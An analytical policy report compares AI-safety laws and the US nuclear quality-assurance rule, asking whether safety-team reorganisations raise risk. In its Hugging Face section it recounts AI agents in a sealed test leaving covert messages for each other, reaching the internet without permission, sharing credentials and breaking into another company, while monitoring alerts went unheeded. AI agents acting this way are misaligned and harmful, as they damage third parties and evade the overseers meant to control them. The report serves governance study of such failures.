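California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires every large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. A large frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

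The framework must describe how the company tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them, uses outside assessors and decides on releases. It must also describe the internal governance practices the company uses to make sure it does these things. SB 53 does not require a safety team, a minimum number of staff or a reporting line.

If a large developer materially modifies its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Whether a reorganisation triggers this requirement therefore depends on how the company wrote its framework. Suppose a developer states in its framework that an independent team of testers, reporting to the chief executive, examines every model before release. If it merges that team into the product-quality department, it must revise the framework and explain why. Otherwise it breaks its own rules and risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million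 per violation. If the developer states only that it tests every model before release, the same merger requires no revision, and the company need not tell anyone.

This gives developers a reason to be vague, because a company that describes its safety organisation precisely takes on duties that a competitor with a vaguer description avoids. A licence could address this by specifying what the description must contain, which SB 53 does only in outline.

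SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. Large developers must give employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers, and may not retaliate against them for reporting. A tester who learns that a merger has severely weakened the testing programme could use this channel. But these protections cover only employees responsible for this work, so a tester who is reassigned to ordinary product engineering may lose them. California's general whistleblower law would still cover reports of illegal conduct.

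New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance with a safety protocol. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments of March 2026 replaced the protocol with a published framework much like California's, including the item on internal governance and the 30-day deadline for publishing modifications. New York also sets a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents, 72 hours against California's usual 15 days, and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither state requires developers to give notice before they reorganise.

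Ordinary employment law comes closer to requiring notice of changes to a safety team. California employers with at least 75 staff at a site must generally give the workers and the state 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people there within 30 days. A developer that cut its testing team from 40 people to 24 would fall below the 50-person threshold, and one that moved all 40 to other jobs would not have laid anyone off.

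### The European rules

The EU asks for more detail about safety staff than either state. The AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models concern systemic risk, meaning serious harm on a large scale. Providers can show they meet these duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have signed it, but Meta declined. The duties have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that breaches them up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

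Commitment 8 of the Code's safety chapter covers responsibility inside the company. Signatories must define who oversees systemic risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who gives the board assurance that it is adequate. They must provide those people with staff, money, information and computing power suited to the level of risk. OpenAI's promise of compute to Superalignment would have fallen under this requirement. Signatories also agree to give staff enough independence to discourage excessive risk-taking.

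A developer that left only two people to test ten models would have trouble defending itself under these terms. But the Code sets no staffing numbers, and each company initially decides for itself what is appropriate. Officials therefore have no organisational baseline against which to measure a loss of capacity.

Each signatory keeps a Safety and Security Framework that describes, among other things, how it allocates responsibility for systemic risk. It must give the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, an unredacted copy of any update within five business days of confirming it. If a developer abolished a head of preparedness post named in its framework, the AI Office should learn of it within about a week of the revision. This is much faster than California's 30 days, and the notice goes to officials who can ask questions, though the public may see only a summary.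 The company still gives notice only after it has made the decision.

The AI Act requires something close to prior approval for some high-risk AI systems, but these rules do not apply to frontier models as such. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that identify people from their faces, must have a quality management system. Under Article 17, this system must cover resource management and set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. For some high-risk systems, an outside assessor, called a notified body, must approve the quality management system before the product goes on sale.

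Annex VII then requires the provider to tell the assessor about any intended change to the approved system. The assessor examines the proposed change, decides whether the changed system would still meet the requirements or needs a new assessment, and gives reasons. The Annex does not expressly forbid the provider from making the change while it waits, but the words "intended" and "proposed" make little sense unless the examination comes first. A provider that had described its testing department in the approved documents would have to submit any plan to merge that department.

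This rule mainly affects biometric systems, because providers of most other stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. From then on, a firm selling face recognition may need an assessor's agreement to reorganise its quality staff, but the developer of a model that can break into company networks will not.

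The table applies each set of rules to the merger of a 40-person testing team into a product-quality department.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Does the merger trigger it? | When does the authority hear? | Who could refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California memorandum | OpenAI | The notice duties, probably not; the committee's approval right, possibly | At a quarterly meeting, if someone raises it | The nonprofit's committee, if its right applies |
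| Delaware statement | OpenAI | Probably not | No fixed time | The same committee |
| SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Only if it materially changes the published framework | Up to 30 days after the modification | Nobody |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | As under SB 53 | As under SB 53 | Nobody |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories | If it changes how the framework allocates responsibility | Within five business days of the confirmed update | Nobody, though the AI Office can investigate |
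| AI Act, Annex VII, from December 2027 | Providers of some high-risk systems | If the approved quality system covers the team | Before the change | The notified body |

### OpenAI's two frameworks

SB 53 and the EU Code both rely on documents that the companies write, so a company can narrow its duties by writing a narrower document. Not For Private Gain accuses OpenAI of doing this.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, is its own policy for deciding whether a model is safe to develop and release. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the Code. The coalition calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework.

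The difference matters most for the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had moved governance decisions to this internal committee. According to Not For Private Gain, the Preparedness Framework makes the group responsible for determining threat models (the ways a model could cause severe harm), whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and whether the safeguards are sufficient. The newer Frontier Governance Framework does not assign the group those responsibilities. It presumably assigns them to someone, because the EU Code requires them to be allocated, but OpenAI could apparently weaken or abolish the group without departing from the framework that SB 53 enforces.

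Other practices weakened in the same way. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI works with third parties to evaluate models and test safeguards, but under the newer document it "may" seek their input. The older framework covers models that OpenAI uses internally, while the newer document mostly concerns models it releases to others. The older framework also commits OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches critical capability in certain fields, and the coalition finds no such promise in the newer document.

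All of this is one advocacy group's reading, and a company could reasonably keep a legal document short. When each broken promise may cost $1 million, lawyers will advise a company to promise only what the law requires and to put its more ambitious aims elsewhere. OpenAI also has not withdrawn the Preparedness Framework, under which it paused some training in August.

Still, the two documents show that a licensing regulator would need to watch for changes to a developer's written commitments as well as to its staffing. No regulator had accepted the Preparedness Framework, so its contents were not commitments and OpenAI could leave them out of the new text without anyone's agreement. Had a regulator accepted it as part of a licence application, replacing it with the Frontier Governance Framework would have reduced OpenAI's commitments, even if the company had not reorganised any staff.

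The Preparedness Framework also no longer matches OpenAI's structure. It provides for a review at least once a year, but by September 2026 OpenAI had not revised it for 17 months. It therefore did not reflect the split between the nonprofit and the company, or the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release, which OpenAI had confirmed to two attorneys general. OpenAI said in August that it would update the document.

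### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company on 16 November 2026, four months after the Hugging Face attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". It alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, missed or ignored signs that its AI agents had escaped, and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the more specific allegation that OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for.

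These claims concern how OpenAI performed its safety functions. The complaint's introduction does not blame merging or disbanding a team, and it infers OpenAI's culture largely from what the company did before the attack. OpenAI disputes this account. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and who pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since.

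The state relies on its Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, the law against endangering rights that the public shares. The caption cites neither SB 53 nor the memorandum, although the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on breaches of other laws. The state argues in part that OpenAI misled the public by describing safeguards it did not maintain. If a court accepts that argument, a developer could be liable for what it publishes about its safety work, even outside its SB 53 framework. A company that advertised an independent testing team and then dissolved it without saying so might face the same claim. But such a case comes after the harm, and a cautious company could avoid it by publishing less.

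According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta wants court orders that OpenAI stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance, along with restitution, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court treated 80 of those incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements to individual users. The orders would probably matter more to OpenAI's safety organisation than the money.

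Delaware is also investigating. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Jennings's department has served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. A year earlier, Jennings had warned that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom" (quoted in Not For Private Gain's *november update*).

None of the orders Bonta reportedly seeks covers how a safety team is staffed or structured, but a court order or settlement could. When Facebook settled a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019, it had to appoint compliance officers whom only an independent board committee could remove. A similar term for OpenAI's head of safety would restrict reorganisation more directly than anything in the memorandum, though it would bind only OpenAI.

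## Whether reorganisations and staff cuts weaken safety

An approval rule is based on the assumption that a reorganisation can make a company less safe, and that the damage can stay hidden until it is too late to prevent harm. AI developers are too new to provide much evidence, so most of it comes from gas plants, refineries, aircraft and nuclear reactors.

### What accident inquiries found

On 25 September 1998 a vessel fractured at Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia. The fire and explosions that followed killed two people and stopped the supply of natural gas for two weeks. A flow of warm oil had stopped earlier that day, and part of the plant became so cold that its steel turned brittle. The operators let warm oil back in without knowing that it could fracture the cold steel.

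Esso had moved the plant's engineers to Melbourne in 1992. Tait and Whitehead (2017) write in *Organisational Change Management* that it did so to cut costs, also redefined the supervisors' jobs, and did not adequately assess the risks of either change. The official inquiry mainly blamed poor training and a lack of knowledge among operators and supervisors. It is less clear how firmly the inquiry blamed the engineers' move, because Tait and Whitehead call the move a "possible contributing factor" in one place and treat it as decisive in another. The weaker wording seems safer, because an engineer on site might have recognised the danger, but nobody can show that the operators would have asked one in time. The plant ran for six years after the move, so any harm the move caused stayed hidden for that long.

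In March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower while starting up a unit, and the resulting explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. In its 2007 report, the US Chemical Safety Board found that a single control-room operator was running three units at the time. Two operators had shared that work until 1999, when the refinery combined their jobs while cutting its fixed costs by 25%. Its training department had also shrunk from 28 people to 8. The board concluded that cost-cutting had impaired safety and that one operator was not enough for the start-up. The link between staff cuts and the accident is more direct here than at Longford, because a second operator would have been watching the tower that overflowed. But some of the tower's instruments had also failed, and two operators might have believed the same wrong reading.

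In Japan, the JCO company restructured its uranium plant at Tokaimura about a year before the accident there in September 1999. Workers poured several times the permitted amount of enriched uranium into a tank, which started a nuclear chain reaction and gave three of them acute radiation syndrome. According to Tait and Whitehead, the restructuring had given the crew more work and night shifts, and its most experienced member had then left because of ill health. The remaining workers were mostly inexperienced and under pressure to finish quickly. The official root causes were weak regulation, a poor safety culture and inadequate training, and the restructuring contributed to them.

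Organisational change can also stop people from finding a danger that already exists. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The design fault behind the fire was decades old. The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a study of the aircraft's hazards a few years before the crash, and Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) concluded that a competent study would have found the fault. Tait and Whitehead trace part of the failure to a 1998 defence review that called for a 20% budget cut. The reorganisation that followed made it less clear who was accountable for safety and moved engineers into general management. The link between the cuts and the poor study is weaker than the link between the study and the crash, since the people who wrote the study could have done it properly even after the cuts.

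The inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia was the most explicit about organisation. Foam struck the shuttle's wing at launch in January 2003, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. NASA had cut the shuttle workforce by roughly 40% over the previous decade, but engineers still noticed the foam strike and asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit. Managers did not obtain the images, and the safety staff, whom the shuttle programme funded, did not press them to. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture contributed to the accident as much as the foam did. It recommended that the shuttle's safety organisation have independent funding and answer to headquarters. A larger staff might not have helped, because the engineers already suspected the problem and could not get anyone to act.

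### What accident reports leave out

Tait and Whitehead, safety engineers at the consultancy Atkins, conclude that every accident they reviewed followed a failure to manage organisational change. They chose the accidents to illustrate that failure, so the pattern is a result of selection bias. To learn whether reorganising raises risk, researchers would also have to count the plants that reorganised and had no accident.

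Suppose ten of an industry's 1,000 plants have a serious accident, and six of those ten had reorganised in the previous five years. If only 200 plants had reorganised, their accident rate was 3% (6 in 200), against 0.5% (4 in 800) for the others, which would be alarming. If 600 had reorganised, the rate was 1% in both groups, and reorganising made no difference. The ten accident reports would be identical in both cases. Large companies reorganise so often that the second case is quite plausible.

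Investigators also judge past decisions knowing that an accident followed. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that learning the outcome of an event makes people judge that outcome to have been more likely, and that they are largely unaware of this effect. An investigator who works backwards from an explosion will nearly always find a budget cut or a new reporting line, and it will look more dangerous than it did to the managers who approved it. A longer gap between a reorganisation and an accident makes it harder to link the two. Many other things changed at the Longford plant in the six years between the engineers' move and the explosion.

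Inquiries are still useful for showing how a change does damage, which statistics rarely reveal. They are most convincing when they identify a task that somebody stopped doing, as at Texas City.

Regulators can assess staff cuts without hindsight bias if they audit staffing before an accident happens. Britain's Nuclear Installations Inspectorate did this in 1999 at British Energy, which had cut its staff after its privatisation in 1996. The inspectors concluded that the company had cut some areas too far and relied too heavily on contractors and overtime. Their finding is a professional judgement about risk, and it cannot show that an accident would have followed.

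### Studies that include the uneventful cases

Studying a whole industry, including the plants where nothing went wrong, is a better test. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) does this for American nuclear power. After states opened their electricity markets to competition, price-regulated utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent producers. The new owners could keep whatever they saved, and some policymakers feared that they would cut spending on safety.

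Hausman used difference-in-differences, which compares the change at the reactors that were sold with the change over the same years at those that were not. If, for example, unplanned shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.6 a year at the sold reactors and from 1.0 to 0.7 at the others, the method would attribute only the extra 0.1 drop to the sales. It assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the sales. That is easier to believe here than in most industries, because state policy strongly influenced which reactors were sold.

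On the measures she examined, safety improved after the sales, and the reactors also produced more electricity. In a shorter article, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), Hausman wrote more cautiously that safety had not worsened and might have improved. Her explanation is that managers in a competitive market have good reason to avoid safety incidents, because a reactor that is shut down has no electricity to sell.

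This is strong evidence against the idea that commercial pressure always erodes safety, but it is weaker evidence about safety teams. Hausman studied reactor sales, and a new owner might cut administrators while keeping every safety engineer. Her measures also rely on fairly common events, whereas a regulator worries most about rare disasters. The reactors stayed under a strict regulator that already controlled some organisational changes, so the result cannot show what the owners would have done without it. The incentive to keep a reactor safe may also weaken as it ages. Hausman noted that American reactors were getting older and that some might struggle to make money, and an owner who expects to close a plant soon has less future income to protect.

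Later research on nursing homes found the opposite. *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (2021), by Atul Gupta and colleagues, found that when private equity firms bought American nursing homes, deaths among short-stay patients rose by about 10% and nursing staff numbers fell. A 2014 study of 300 European hospitals by Linda Aiken and colleagues found that each extra patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds that a surgical patient would die within 30 days. The hospital result is only a correlation, since hospitals with few nurses may have other problems. But neither study chose its cases because they had bad outcomes.

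One plausible reason for the difference is how soon poor safety reduces the owner's income. A reactor operator loses income as soon as a reactor shuts down. A nursing home may keep its residents and income while care gets worse, because families cannot easily judge its quality. A frontier developer that weakens its testing team is probably more like the nursing home, at least until something goes visibly wrong. Its customers cannot see which tests it skipped, and it may gain revenue by releasing the model sooner.

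### The Hugging Face attack

OpenAI changed its safety organisation twice in July 2026, the month in which its models attacked Hugging Face, but the timing alone does not show that the changes led to the attack. The models were taking a cybersecurity test in environments that OpenAI intended to be sealed. They found that they could leave messages for each other and reach the internet through a shared server that supplied software packages. When they got stuck on the exercises, some searched for solutions on other companies' systems.

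Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The 27 June alert appears in OpenAI's longer technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised. Wired reported the merger of the safety and research teams. Wong's *OpenAI safety head Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle, says Wired* relayed that report on 11 July, and TNW says Wired published it on a Friday, which must be 10 July.

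| Date in 2026 | The attack and OpenAI's response | Safety organisation |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message on the server | |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission; an internal team notices this and the messages | |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff let the test continue | |
| 4–8 July | The server fails; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing; agents start a new message board | |
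| 10 July | Agents find and share working Hugging Face credentials | Wired reports the merger |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and attack OpenAI's own server again | |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects the activity, connects it to Hugging Face and discloses its role | |
| End of July | | OpenAI splits up Preparedness, according to the Financial Times |
| 7 August | OpenAI says its Astra model may have critical cyber capabilities | |
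| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks | OpenAI denies disbanding Preparedness |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run | |

The reported Preparedness change therefore came after the attack and cannot have caused it. The merger is not a much more likely cause. By the time Wired reported it, the agents had been using the server for two months, and OpenAI had already missed good chances to stop them in late May and on 27 June. The company may have spent weeks planning the merger, which could have distracted staff, but no published evidence suggests this. The departures of senior safety staff that Axios reported in July and August also came too late to explain the missed warnings, though they may make the next warning harder to recognise.

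Earlier changes could have mattered more. OpenAI had spread its preparedness work over several teams by 2025. According to 龙's *OpenAI内部动荡加剧*, a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting, the company had also been reorganised nearly five times in 2026 by mid-August. Frequent changes can leave staff unsure who needs to know about a problem. One OpenAI team had seen the messages in late May, but the leaders who handled the server failure on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what the agents were doing with it. They accidentally wiped the board when they had the server rebuilt, then allowed testing to resume.

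OpenAI accepts that weak escalation contributed to the attack, but it does not mention the reorganisations, and teams in stable companies also fail to talk to each other. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI had software that monitors a model's written reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI later estimated that the version it was using in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. A central risk team might have chosen to monitor these tests, but OpenAI has not said who decided which tests to monitor.

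Comparison with other developers further weakens the case against the reorganisations. By mid-August every major AI laboratory had reported cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). An article republished by Representative Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), names Anthropic and Meta, and reports that an outside testing company's mistake gave Meta's model access to the internet. This comparison is much less rigorous than a study like Hausman's. Nobody has published how many such tests each company ran, so we cannot tell whether OpenAI's rate of incidents was unusual.

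The independent investigation was not designed to settle this question. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI by two staff of the research group METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They studied the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, a period that excludes the warning in late May. A letter of 9 September published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked OpenAI why it had provided data for only a limited period and how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 covert messages that its agents posted on public websites. An organisational inquiry would also need to establish who was on call on 27 June, who was told by the team that saw the messages in May, and whether either group had recently lost staff or changed managers.

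On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical capabilities in Astra. It later disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its August slowdown included a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and a longer hold on its largest planned run. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development for safety reasons.

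The attack is another reason not to credit the reorganisation with this restraint. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in its own announcement it named the attack as one of two reasons for the slowdown. A company that has just attacked another firm by accident will probably be careful for a while, however it arranges its staff. The attack may also have prompted the Preparedness change, since OpenAI's president justified the restructuring by citing the need for stronger safeguards. If so, anyone who simply counted incidents at companies that reorganise would mistake a response to an incident for its cause.

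### Which features of a change matter most

The strongest evidence links harm to lost knowledge. At Longford and Tokaimura, the people present did not understand the danger when something unusual happened. The derailment at Hatfield in England, which killed four people in October 2000, followed a similar pattern. The privatisation of British Rail had divided the railway among many companies and left maintenance to contractors. Tait and Whitehead report that the industry knew about the metal fatigue and had thorough maintenance procedures, but that the maintenance staff lacked the knowledge and experience those procedures required. Knowledge can be lost when very few staff leave, as at Tokaimura, where the crew lost one experienced worker.

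There is nearly as much evidence that authority matters. NASA's engineers could request images but not require them. Responsibility can also be lost between organisations. At the Paks nuclear plant in Hungary, a contractor's cleaning tank overheated in 2003 and damaged 30 fuel assemblies. The plant had contracted out the cleaning in 2000 and later expanded the job, but its reactor operations staff had never reviewed the procedures. OpenAI's remedies suggest that authority was a weakness there too. The company is writing clearer rules on which teams must respond to a warning and who can stop a test or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

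Independence is harder to separate from authority, and the case for it depends heavily on Columbia. In the most relevant AI example, Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI fired three safety staff around the start of October. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and one of those two, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR. OpenAI said that all three had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the attack. The three deny any foul play in their dealings with METR, and say that the dismissals have made colleagues afraid to speak up. Nobody outside OpenAI can yet tell whether they are right about their colleagues, but if they are, losing three people may have done more damage than a much larger cut that left everyone else free to report bad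 news.

Staff numbers alone are the weakest guide to whether a reorganisation or cut weakens safety. They matter most where people do the work by hand and in real time, as nurses and control-room operators do, and less where software does much of it, as in AI monitoring. AI monitoring also depends on computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. A developer that shrinks a monitoring team most needs to keep the people who can recognise a strange result, and to give them the power to stop a test.

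## The US nuclear rule on reducing quality assurance commitments

Since 1983, American nuclear power plants have needed approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses them, for some changes to their safety organisation. The requirement is in section 50.54(a) of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.54(a)). It covers quality assurance, which includes checking other people's safety work. Whether a change needs approval depends on how it affects the company's commitments. The company may dissolve a department without approval if it still meets them, but it may need approval to delete even one sentence that contains a commitment.

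### How a description becomes a commitment

Quality assurance is the planned, systematic work that gives good reason to expect that a part of a nuclear plant will function properly. When a plant replaces a cooling pump, for example, somebody has to check the design, the supplier, the welds and the records. A quality assurance programme assigns these tasks, sets rules for doing them, and includes checks on the programme itself.

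Appendix B to Part 50, which the NRC's predecessor issued in 1970, contains 18 criteria for such a programme. The first, on organisation, requires quality staff to have enough authority and freedom to identify problems, recommend solutions and verify that colleagues have acted on them. They must also report to a high enough level of management and be sufficiently independent of cost and schedule when either conflicts with safety. Later criteria bar inspectors from inspecting their own work and auditors from auditing areas they are directly responsible for. Appendix B does not prescribe a department, an organisation chart or a staffing level.

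Each company therefore describes its own arrangements in its safety analysis report, the main technical document supporting its licence, or in a separate document that the report refers to. A description typically covers the posts responsible for quality, their duties and powers, who reports to whom, how often auditors visit each part of the plant, and which technical standards the company follows. The NRC accepts the description if it satisfies appendix B.

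Once the NRC accepts a company's description of its quality assurance programme, the company must run the programme as described, because section 50.54(a) makes this a condition of its licence. For example, Appendix B requires periodic audits but sets no interval. If a company writes that it will audit its welding every 12 months and the NRC accepts this, the company must do so, even if the NRC has agreed that a neighbouring plant may audit every 24 months.

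Before 1983, a company could rewrite the description of its quality assurance programme after the NRC had accepted it. The NRC said it introduced the new rule because some companies had been changing their programmes without informing it, an explanation the industry later quoted in *Petition for Rulemaking (PRM-50-62) by the Nuclear Energy Institute* (Norry, 1995). A few companies had ended up with programmes that broke NRC regulations. The NRC worried that unreported changes could let serious defects develop in a plant's design, construction or operation.

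### How a company makes a change

The company first decides for itself whether a proposed change would reduce its commitments, by comparing the new text with the accepted description. If it finds no reduction, it can make the change immediately and report it to the NRC in the next periodic update of its safety analysis report. Section 50.71(e) allows up to 24 months between updates, so the NRC may not learn of a change for about two years.

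If the company finds that a change would reduce its commitments, it may not make the change until the NRC has accepted it. The company must send the NRC every affected page, with a covering letter that identifies the change, gives the reason for it, and explains why the revised programme would still satisfy both appendix B and the commitments the NRC had accepted. The company keeps a copy of the letter for three years.

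The last item in the letter is awkward, because a company that is reducing a commitment cannot also claim to satisfy it in full. The sensible reading is that the company must show that it still meets its other commitments. The NRC presumably judges the change mainly against appendix B, so the test for granting approval differs from the test for whether a company must ask for it. For example, a company that has committed to audits every 12 months needs approval to switch to 24, but it will probably get it if the NRC has accepted 24 months elsewhere. Companies that promised more than the minimum have to ask more often, which gives new applicants a reason to promise little. SB 53 gives AI developers a similar incentive.

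The change counts as accepted when the company receives a letter from the NRC saying so, or 60 days after filing, whichever comes first. The rule is worded as a requirement for prior approval, but it effectively gives the NRC 60 days to object.

The provision does not pause the deadline if the NRC asks a question on day 50. OpenAI's memorandum with California is stricter, because incomplete notices do not count. The lack of a pause could matter because some filings are hard to judge quickly. *Partial Granting of Petition for Rulemaking Submitted by the Nuclear Energy Institute* (Travers, 1998), a paper that the NRC's executive director sent to its commissioners, noted that many reviews were routine but others needed frequent discussions and several months of staff time. A company that relied on the deadline while the NRC was still asking questions would take a risk, because the NRC could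 later inspect the programme and order the company to change it.

### The industry asks for a narrower trigger

By the 1990s companies and the NRC were arguing about what counted as a reduction. In June 1995 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to replace the test. It said NRC staff sometimes demanded approval for any change to a quality programme, however little the change mattered to safety. The list of disputed changes attached to Norry's memo includes changes in company organisation, less frequent audits, and the adoption of newer technical standards.

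The institute estimated that these disputes cost the industry more than $1 million a year. It also claimed that companies sometimes put off improvements to their quality programmes because the NRC might call them reductions. The second complaint is more serious, since it would mean the rule made some plants less safe. But the institute named no plant and described no individual filing in its petition, so it is hard to tell how often the NRC held up a harmless reorganisation or discouraged a useful one.

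The institute wanted quality programmes to follow the rule for physical changes to a plant, 10 CFR 50.59. Under that rule as it then stood, a company needed approval only if a change altered the technical specifications, which are operating limits in the licence, or raised an "unreviewed safety question". A change raised such a question if it could do any of the following:

- make an accident or equipment failure that the company had already analysed more likely or more harmful;
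- create the possibility of a new kind of accident or failure;
- reduce a safety margin.

The NRC received comments from 17 parties. The institute and ten plant operators supported the petition, and six members of the public, two of whom worked in the nuclear field, opposed it. Some opponents thought that companies would use the new freedom to cut safety jobs. Others pointed out that there was no guidance for applying the proposed test to a quality programme, and no good set of indicators for whether the programme had got worse.

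The NRC refused the proposed test for a similar reason. Engineers can work out how much water a replacement pump will deliver and roughly how often it will fail. But according to the NRC's *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs* (1999), nobody could predict with any certainty how a change in organisational responsibilities or training would affect whether safety equipment worked when needed. The industry had proposed no usable method, and the NRC had none. Travers warned that companies using the test could make harmful changes without asking the NRC, such as reducing the independence of inspectors.

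The NRC was probably right about this. A company that must show only that a reorganisation raises no unreviewed safety question will nearly always succeed, because no calculation could show that it does raise one. For example, the engineers' move away from Longford in 1992 might well have passed such a test.

But the same lack of measurement weakens the case for the existing rule. Travers conceded that neither the industry nor the NRC had determined how much each quality control adds to safety. The staff believed from judgement and experience that the controls helped. The paper calls the reduction-in-commitment test effective, but a paragraph later calls it "no longer an appropriate criterion" because experience had shown that some commitments matter much more than others.

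The staff considered two other triggers. The table compares all four, using the example of a company that wants to audit its welding every 24 months instead of every 12.

| Trigger | When the company must ask | Would less frequent audits need approval? | The NRC's decision for quality programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure from commitment | It would do something different from what it had promised | Yes | Rejected, because it would not end the disputes |
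| Reduction in commitment | It would be bound to less | Yes, unless an exemption applies | Kept, with new exemptions |
| Decrease in effectiveness | The programme would work less well | Only if the company thinks auditors would miss more | Rejected, because it would cause similar arguments |
| Unreviewed safety question | An accident could become more likely or worse, or a margin smaller | Probably not, since nobody can calculate the effect | Rejected as unsuited to organisational changes |

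### The six exemptions

The NRC granted the petition in part. It kept the test but listed six kinds of change that would no longer count as reductions, in addition to spelling corrections and similar edits. The institute had already accepted this compromise at meetings in 1998, although companies got much less than they had asked for.

| A company may, without approval | On condition that |
|---|---|
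| Adopt a newer quality standard | The NRC has approved the standard |
| Use an alternative or exception that the NRC has already approved | The NRC gave its reasons in a safety evaluation, and they apply to the company's own plant |
| Replace specific job titles with generic ones | The titles make each post's function clear |
| Replace detailed organisation charts with generic charts or text | The new version shows relationships, authority and responsibilities |
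| Delete text that repeats NRC guides or quality standards | The company remains committed to those guides or standards |
| Reorganise | Quality staff keep the authority and freedom they need, including independence from cost and schedule |

The NRC described all six as administrative or routine. This seems fair for the first five, but merging two departments is not a clerical matter. When the agency explained why the exemptions would do no harm, it gave typing errors, generic charts, duplicated text and alternatives it had already approved as examples, but no reorganisations.

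The sixth exemption matters most for anyone who wants to copy the rule. It lets a company change its organisation without approval if the people who perform quality functions still have the necessary authority and freedom, including "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". The NRC added that quality staff must still report to an adequate level of management. It was most concerned about auditing, inspection and procurement, where the people who check the work should be independent of those who do it.

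Many reorganisations meet this condition. A company would not need approval to merge its auditors and inspectors under one director outside the production department, move the group to another building, or split it in two. The condition would be harder to meet if the company disbanded the inspection group and assigned the inspectors to maintenance crews, because they would then report to the people whose work they inspect.

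The condition covers the authority and independence of quality staff, but not their number or knowledge. A company that cut its quality staff from 40 people to 24 might still qualify if those who remained had the same powers and reporting line. Appendix B would require them to keep up with the audits and inspections. The NRC could therefore act once the work fell behind, but it could not have objected to the cut beforehand. The accident inquiries linked harm most strongly to lost knowledge, which is a good reason not to rely on this exemption alone. British regulators use an organisational baseline partly to catch such losses.

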